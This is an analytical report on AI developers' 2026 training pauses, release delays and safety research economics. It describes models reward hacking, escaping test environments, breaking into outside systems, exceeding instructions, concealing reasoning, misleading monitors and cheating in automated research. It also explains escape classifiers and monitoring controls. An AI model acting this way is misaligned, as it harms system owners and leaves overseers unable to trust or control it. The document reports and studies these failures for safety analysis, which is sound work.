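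Anthropic had also committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company replaced the rule that a failed test stops training with a published list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that Anthropic calls these public goals, not commitments.

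Anthropic based its defence on the effect of one developer pausing alone. It had hoped other developers would follow its example, and OpenAI and Google did publish similar frameworks. But no other developer promised to stop training, and the US government passed no law requiring it. The gu-log commentary calls the reasoning pragmatic but "deeply unsettling". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is harsher about Anthropic's later pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, because the company would be free of the pledge if even one rival refused.

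A lone pause may achieve little if rivals carry on, but a promise that lapses when it becomes expensive doesn't protect the public when they need it. The change also weakens the commercial case for safety research. A safety team that solved a problem could previously end a pause that the company was otherwise bound to continue, but management can now decide to go ahead without the solution.

Anthropic has still delayed a good deal of work since the change. Withdrawing a promise to pause is therefore poor evidence that a company will never pause, though it makes the timing of any pause harder for outsiders to predict.

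### The delays of 2026

The table lists the main delays in the order they began. Here, "incident" means that a model had already taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

| Start | What stopped | Trigger | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's release of Mythos | Concern about its hacking ability | Until June | The hold ended |
| April | Changes to Anthropic's training environments | Faults found by monitoring | About a month | Repaired environments returned to use |
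| April | Most new features for Anthropic's products | Expected security risks | Until early summer for most teams | Teams returned after meeting security criteria |
| July–August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Mainly an incident | Two weeks | Training resumed under stricter controls |
| August | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Test results on hacking | Several weeks | Restricted launch in September |
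| August | Anthropic's tests of hacking ability and riskier training environments | Incidents | Several weeks | Most work resumed |
| September | Training of OpenAI's most advanced models | Incidents | No end date at the time | OpenAI set a condition for resuming |
| September | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed safety tests | Past its planned October launch | OpenAI still called it delayed in November |
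| November | First stage of training for Anthropic's next flagship model | Precaution | At least six weeks | Planned start in January |

#### Faults Anthropic caught during training

Several of these delays concern reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A badly designed task may reward cheating, a problem researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. The company went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the tasks and continued training.

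By spring, Anthropic was creating practice tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt its system for making and reviewing them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks in use. The freeze applied to changes, so training did not necessarily stop, and Anthropic has not named any product that the freeze delayed.

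An experiment supports the company's view that this work was worthwhile. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and to please a grader, it gave advice on making biological weapons. None of the public Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same hacking simulations behaved as badly. The experiment shows what training on a high concentration of bad tasks can do, but not how much worse the public models would have been without the freeze.

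Concern about a model's abilities can cause a much longer delay than a fault in its training. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that in April Anthropic said it would not release Mythos publicly because of its hacking ability. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of its several-month lead. The safeguards for general customers now include classifiers that block requests for malware and attacks. Such safeguards can let a developer serve a larger market, since Anthropic gives only selected partners access to Mythos 5, which runs without them.

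#### OpenAI's August pause and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed down partly because, in July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

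In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that after testing Astra, a model it had not yet released, it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development at this threshold while it worked out protections, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

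On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other jobs involving Astra. OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work when moving jobs to its newly secured computers, so the pause favoured safety research over other uses of the same models.

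OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden its systems. The incident therefore seems a more likely cause of the pause than Astra's test results, which explain the additional restrictions on Astra.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level, but it judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. When tested with forbidden hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of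 runs, and Astra in none.

This is the clearest case in which safety work permitted a release, but the evidence is limited because OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself. Astra still complied with 8.5 percent of the forbidden requests, and a stronger model could do more harm each time it complied.

The launch also depended on restricting part of the product. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to advanced hacking abilities first, then expand access for people who defend computer systems. Other customers would get a model that refused advanced hacking tasks and might sometimes interrupt harmless ones. In terms of the smaller-of-two rule, OpenAI sold most of Astra's capability in full and restricted one ability.

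We can't calculate how much revenue the delay cost, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra before it slowed the work. The largest training run resumed on 28 August. The large runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra, so delaying them affected later products more than the September launch.

#### Anthropic's paused tests and training environments

Anthropic's August pause also followed incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security tests. The company stopped outside tests of hacking ability on unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which its models practise, for several weeks. Anthropic told Axios that it used the time to add live monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after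 Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

The main remedy was a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a modified version for training, because a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier. Safety research allowed training to resume, though Anthropic did not link the pause to any model's release date.

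Some of the work Anthropic stopped was itself safety research. Developers test a model's hacking ability to find out whether it is dangerous, so the company learned less about its unreleased models while the tests were on hold. If it needed those results before a launch, an unsafe test could delay a product that had no fault.

In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had also given it no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A release decision based on weak tests can look like a success for safety research until an incident exposes the fault. The developer then has to pause, and a better test could have avoided both the pause and any harm.

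#### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. It again paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The second pause came less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, so the August measures had evidently not solved the whole problem.

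A few days later, OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

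Customers want persistent agents, but a persistent agent may also keep looking for a way around a restriction. The simple rule treats capability (C) and the level a developer can handle safely (S) as separate numbers, but in this case a gain in capability may have lowered the level OpenAI could handle safely. If so, more training of the same kind could have made the model harder to release.

OpenAI lost less revenue by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra than the model would have earned, because many customers could buy GPT-6 Astra instead. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had also just added two more GPT-6 models and planned others. The net loss from holding the model back is the extra profit it would have brought in, minus whatever a faulty agent would have cost OpenAI and its customers.

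News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. Inc. Russia reports that on 18 November the company was still describing a delay and said it needed time to meet its own standards. By then, OpenAI had also introduced Control Room, a system that lets it monitor the computing jobs its models run internally and stop them if it detects a threat.

#### Anthropic's six-week delay

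No incident prompted Anthropic's last delay of the year, according to Amodei's essay of 30 November. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, to improve alignment and strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called this a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said Anthropic would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by January.

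UA.News reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. The new model may therefore arrive less than six weeks late, unless Anthropic extends the delay.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Tech Trenches. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company delayed the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. This delay matches the example with C = 10 and S = 8, because Anthropic already has the capability and research on classifiers could let it sell those models.

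Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay to pretraining, because only the company knew the original date and it alone decides when the work is good enough. The article concedes that some delay probably did occur, since Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus to investors, where false statements carry legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had criticized both companies' earlier pauses more broadly, telling Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

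Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. That rise is weak evidence of how investors thought the delay would affect profit, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that same day.

#### The 14-day wait

In the same essay, Amodei said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security teams may use it immediately. He wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a government agency extend the wait.

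The cost depends on how much the new model would have accelerated research. Researchers can still use older models while they wait. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait costs 2.3 days of progress at the new speed:

14 × (1 − 1/1.2) ≈ 2.3

A wait of 60 to 90 days sets a developer back 10 to 15 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the setback grows to 7 days under Anthropic's rule and 30 to 45 days under the proposed law. The rule therefore slows a developer most when AI contributes most to building its successor. Amodei likewise compares the rule to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from accelerating.

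The wait also gives safety teams two weeks with a stronger model than capability researchers can use. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith recommends this general approach of directing AI labour towards safety in particular. The head start could raise S before the next rise in C. Two weeks is short for most research, however, and Anthropic decides for itself which projects count as safety. Since some safety work also advances capability, the company could comply with the rule and still speed up its next model.

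### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the report drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They described debates over whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones.

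Their concerns included reward hacking and models that conceal their reasoning. Some internal models had reportedly given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a test may overstate S, and a developer could release a model above the level it can handle while believing it has met its threshold. This problem would get worse if stronger models are better at hiding their aims.

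Business Today reports that some of the employees considered the problems fixable, while others wanted training to stop. One option under consideration was to offer strong models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, without giving the public their full capabilities. This would let a company earn money from a model before it had made every use safe.

These accounts deserve attention because the sources had access that outsiders lack, but they are hard to assess. The sources were anonymous, people with concerns may have been more willing to talk, and outsiders cannot examine the models. The report shows serious disagreement inside both companies, but not how many employees hold each view.

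Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new requirements that could slow releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold a model back "even when it costs us" and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Agents that companies were still testing had broken into outside systems that summer, which supports the spokesperson's last point. A threshold that applies only when a product goes on sale would come too late to prevent such harm.

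## Whether product work helps safety research

Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, writes in *The Checklist* (2024) that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. If Anthropic ran short of computing power, botched a major training run or missed an important change in methods, he thinks it would lose most of its chance to contribute. Until AI can do any job that a person can do remotely, he therefore calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety constraints that may be very demanding. Once such AI exists, he wants Anthropic to release it widely and reasonably soon, partly to remain viable as a business.

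Bowman was giving his own view, and he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. But the reasoning is common among people who work on safety at AI companies:

1. The most useful safety research needs frontier models.
2. Frontier models cost a great deal of money.
3. Products bring in that money.
4. Product work therefore supports safety research.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that its founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps starting within a decade. Researchers who expect this have little time to wait for cheaper ways to study powerful models. But even if all three of the argument's premises are true, product work may hasten the dangers that the research is meant to prevent.

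### Research that needs a frontier model

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes such a race but gives two reasons why safety research might depend on frontier AI. Researchers need strong systems to study, because results from weak ones may not carry over. Strong systems can also do some of the research themselves.

Outsiders can already study strong systems to some extent. Five independent researchers wrote *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), testing models through the same interfaces that developers sell to customers. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a mostly academic team ran 53 models through 56 tests using about 1,050 hours on H200 chips. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, that comes to $4,200, which many universities could afford.

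An outsider who buys access to a finished model cannot examine its weights, its training tasks or its earlier versions. Anthropic needed that kind of internal access to catch the faults in its Mythos model during training. Anyone can download and examine the weights of open models, but these models are usually weaker than the best closed ones. Outsiders also get each closed model only after its release, which is too late to study the kind of accident that happened during internal tests in 2026.

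However, researchers who need access to unreleased models don't have to work for the developer. METR, for example, examined Anthropic from the inside. Somebody would still have to build frontier models, but if developers gave more outsiders this kind of access, it wouldn't have to be the people most worried about safety.

A developer could also do much of this research from slightly behind the frontier, because a company a few months behind the leader could study nearly the same failures. The access argument therefore justifies staying close to the frontier, while wanting to sell the best product is a separate reason to be ahead of it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. The post says Anthropic later released Claude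 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. This is a critic's account and partly concerns what people understood from the company's leaders.

### Whether the money reaches safety teams

Customers have only recently begun to pay for most of Anthropic's work. In 2025, the company had revenue of about $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Revenue therefore covered about 36 percent of operating costs, and investors paid for the rest. The Indian Express reported after the public filing that the operating loss fell to $693 million in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, so revenue covered about 96 percent of costs. Even the earlier investors presumably expected Claude to sell, so expected product sales helped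 fund the research before actual sales were high enough to do so.

Mowshowitz calculates that by October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. The company could therefore hire more safety researchers without increasing its sales. But it needs revenue in the longer term because it has signed computing agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally that The Indian Express cites.

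The best evidence on safety's share of compute is still the sample week in July, when safety research received about 6 percent of research compute and, as The Indian Express reports, 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether safety's share of all compute stayed constant while the company's computing costs nearly quadrupled in a year. If it did, spending on compute for safety also nearly quadrupled. That would be the best case for the argument that product work helps safety research, since a small share of a fast-growing company's spending can pay for a lot of research.

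Much of the new revenue also has to pay for the next model. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve its own successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Such a business can fund more safety research than a university can, but it would find it hard to stop funding capability research.

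Selling products also influences which safety methods researchers look for. Bowman wants methods that work without elaborate restrictions or constant monitoring by experts, because those requirements would make a wide release impossible. This encourages researchers to find general methods that need few resources and that other developers could use too. It could also turn them away from a safer method that needs more resources and suits only a model kept inside the company.

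### Less time at each level of capability

Revenue can speed up capability research as well as safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. But if revenue causes the speedup, it can also fund more safety research in that time.

Gan's equation for the pace of capability research, described earlier, shows how the two effects compare. With an exponent of ½, the time a developer spends at each level is proportional to 1/√(xK), where K is its total compute and x is the share for capability research. Suppose safety research has the same diminishing returns, so that its monthly output is proportional to √(sK), where s is safety's share. The safety work done at each level is then proportional to

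√(sK) / √(xK) = √(s/x)

A developer's total compute doesn't change how much safety research it has done by the time it reaches each new capability level. If it doubles its compute without changing the shares, safety research and capability progress both go 41 percent faster. If it instead raises safety research from 5 to 10 percent of compute and cuts capability research from 50 to 45 percent, it does 49 percent more safety research at each level.

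This result depends on the assumption of equal diminishing returns. If the output of safety research rose in proportion to compute, doubling K would yield 41 percent more safety work at each level. The formula also describes a developer whose own spending determines how soon the next level arrives. If rivals would reach that level on the same date anyway, extra money for one company's safety team is more clearly useful.

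Some preparation takes time however much money a developer has. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention legislation, public deliberation and agreements between countries, none of which a larger computing budget can speed up much. Faster capability research leaves less time for this work.

### AI systems as safety researchers

The best evidence that stronger models can raise the output of safety work is an August 2026 study from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to retrain other models to remove ten known faults.

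| Failure | What the faulty model does | Model that the agents retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick prompt | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data or tool output it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
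| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when pressured | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a substitute for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
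| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed published research. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor. The monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If it approved the code, the agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code.

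The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests, so scores of 0.4 and 0.1 on two tests would give √(0.4 × 0.1), or 0.2. A method had to improve the model's result on every test to score above zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

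For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents were never told about. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They did better than no treatment in nearly all of the automated audits, in which an AI system tries to provoke the bad behaviour over one or more turns of conversation.

#### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human comparison covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the ten. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

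The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every test. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead is luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which made the human record easy to beat. Researchers at the largest developers might also have done better with more time, money and incentive.

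The difference in cost is more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Model fees for five agents working the full 48 hours would total $960, not counting the chips they needed for training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results. For problems that a program can score, a safety team can now buy many attempts for very little money.

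Most of this work needed no access to unreleased models, because the agents ran on a model that Anthropic sells and retrained small open ones. The exception was an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After retraining on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same audit, and the result covers only ten kinds of behaviour, so it does not show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

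#### Harder failures

People chose the ten failures and the tests, so the study does not show that AI agents can find failures nobody has described. It also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. The main experiments all used the same model to do the research, so they cannot show how much a stronger model would help.

Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If AI made capability research three times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, developers would reach each new level of capability with a third less safety work done than before.

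The researchers also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

A more serious difficulty arises when nobody can score the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. For example, an agent might write a long argument that the next model will remain honest after it becomes more capable than its developers. If the argument contains a subtle error that both people and other agents miss, the developer will wrongly believe that it has solved the problem, even if the agent did not intend to deceive anyone. For such tasks,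 more output from AI agents could make a developer more confident without making its models safer.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Product work might help safety more directly if better models were simply safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this idea on the models of the time. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of capability, such as mathematics and general knowledge. After putting the tests on a common scale, they combined them into one capability score for each model:

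capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's standardised score on the first test, and w₁ is that test's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard method, sets the weights so that the combined score varies as much as possible between models. This single score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 tests.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model.

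| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising strong AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration | Being as confident as accuracy justifies | 0.20 |
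| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Committing few ethical violations in text games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the four tests at the top of the table were at least as closely related to capability as ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests had this problem. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety, and warned that companies could do this to look responsible and researchers to win grants.

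#### What later studies found

Later work supports the general finding, but with exceptions. Desai and colleagues found that scores on tests of ethics and bias still tended to rise with capability in 2026, while scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour fell. In tests of refusal, models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and capability did not explain this pattern. The main results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

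*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models. Wang and colleagues found that results depended on the kind of safety measured. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, those with more knowledge were better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). When the researchers expanded the blackmail and secret-leaking comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and they could not tell whether the change was due to chance.

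Small samples can mislead badly here. Wang and colleagues first saw an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A more durable finding was that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on their developer. This suggests that developers' choices matter, although the study cannot show which ones.

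#### Why the correlation does not credit safety research

A safety score that rises with capability is not evidence that safety research raised it. The ETHICS benchmark tests whether a model recognises right and wrong in everyday situations, so a model that understands language better will score higher even if its developer employs no safety researchers. Rich developers may also spend more on both capability and safety, so the two could rise together without either causing the other.

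A correlation near zero does not show that safety research failed. Suppose that, without safety training, a stronger model would be 20 percentage points more likely to help with a cyberattack, and the training removes that increase. The safety score then stays level from one model to the next and the correlation is zero, even though the training prevented a large increase in danger.

Measuring the effect of safety research requires comparing the same model with and without it, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT and Chen and colleagues did with their small models. Correlations across finished models can't replace that comparison.

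They are still useful for choosing what to work on. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers leave problems that larger models will probably solve anyway and concentrate on those that persist or get worse. Product work will probably make models better at recognising moral considerations without help from a safety team. It will also tend to give them more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and a safety team may be needed to prevent its misuse.

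### When a stronger developer spends more on safety

A developer that is further ahead may also feel able to do more for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that cares about safety as much as its critics do but has to hurry, perhaps because a rival is a year behind. If each gain in capability is worth less to this developer than the last, anything that makes it more capable will lead it to give up more speed for safety.

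An invented example shows how much that condition matters. A developer has a fixed number of research teams. The first team it assigns to safety is worth 7, the second 5, the third 3 and the fourth 1. If capability work has diminishing returns, successive capability teams are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If it has rising returns, they are worth 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12.

| | Best use of 3 teams | Best use of 6 teams |
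|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to capability | 2 capability, 1 safety | 4 capability, 2 safety |
| Rising returns to capability | 3 safety | 6 capability |

With rising returns, the developer abandons safety research when it grows, because six capability teams together are worth 42 and any mix of safety and capability teams is worth less. With diminishing returns, it doubles its safety research, but safety's share of the teams stays at one third. If capability research speeds up along with safety research, the developer may be no better prepared when it reaches the next level.

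Diminishing returns are plausible for a developer with a comfortable lead, which gains little from being slightly further ahead, but less so for one that expects a large reward for being the first to build AI that can improve itself. Anthropic's warning that it will lose to its rivals without such AI suggests that it expects such a reward to at least some extent.

Redwood Research also expects the effect to be weaker in practice because capability advances spread between companies through products, hiring, conversation and hacking. If a rival soon copies the advance that gave a careful developer its lead, the developer is under as much time pressure as before, and both companies have stronger models to make safe.

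## Which safety research companies choose to do

A developer that spends more on safety still has to choose which problems to work on. Developers know better than outsiders which research is profitable, so their choices are a clue to how safety research affects products. If they mostly study faults that bother customers and leave the rest to universities, research on some safety topics probably helps product work, while research on others does little for it.

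A company's choice of safety topics is only indirect evidence that safety research complements capability research, because safety research can be worth doing even if it doesn't become more valuable as capability research grows. For example, a company would still have a good reason to study honesty if it gained as much from making a weak model honest as from making a strong one honest.

### Eighty papers from three companies

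Delaney and colleagues went through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a public archive of research papers, to find out what the companies were working on. They searched the archive for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They read each paper's title and abstract, chose the single category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

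They also judged how much incentive companies had to work on each topic, whether or not the companies had published on it. They considered three incentives: reputation, which attracts customers and staff; regulation, since some research helps a company comply with the law; and usefulness, meaning any improvement to the product itself. The table summarises their judgements about usefulness alongside the number of papers.

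| Kind of research | Papers | Expected effect on the product's usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Large for RLHF, little so far for more speculative methods |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows use where mistakes are costly, sometimes with lower peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Indirect, because testers learn how to get more out of a model |
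| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Possibly negative, since some remedies would limit what agents can do |
| Honest AI | 3 | Large, if the methods work |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely to help current products |
| Unlearning | 2 | None, except that a less risky model has more uses |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Valuable as companies sell more agents |
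| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | None, except that a company could use models it does not fully trust |

By these judgements, 44 of the 80 papers were on topics that should make products more useful (human feedback, robustness, honesty and multi-agent safety). Another 28, on interpretability and evaluations, could help indirectly. Only 8 were on the five topics with little or no direct benefit.

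Product value therefore seems to influence what companies study, but it does not explain all of their choices. Only three papers were on honesty, although customers would pay for a model that makes fewer things up. The 31 papers on human feedback include some on methods such as debate, which were years away from any product. Interpretability had the second-most papers, although its benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability research helps companies recruit technical staff, or that its high ranking reflects the history and values of Anthropic, which wrote 12 of the papers.

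A company can also have reasons to avoid a research topic that are unrelated to its product. Building a deliberately deceptive model, even a small one, might alarm the public and strengthen the case for new rules. After an accident, a court might be more likely to find the company negligent if its own research had revealed the danger. Conversely, a company may be tempted to work on evaluations because designing the tests itself can influence what regulators later require, and it may prefer tests that its models will pass.

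In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They were right about control, at least. In 2026, after their models had broken into real systems, Anthropic introduced a classifier for escape attempts and OpenAI introduced its Control Room. Both are meant to limit the harm from models that act against their developers' intentions. Accidents were therefore as much of an incentive for this work as customers were.

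### Companies and universities compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a larger count that also covers what happens once customers are using a product. It collected 9,439 generative AI papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. A keyword search followed by a check with a language model left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The language model then sorted these into eight categories.

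Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues usually count in fractions. A company that supplied two of a paper's ten authors gets credit for 0.2 of a paper. By this count, safety and reliability made up about a sixth of the companies' generative AI papers and an eighth of the universities', but the companies chose different safety topics.

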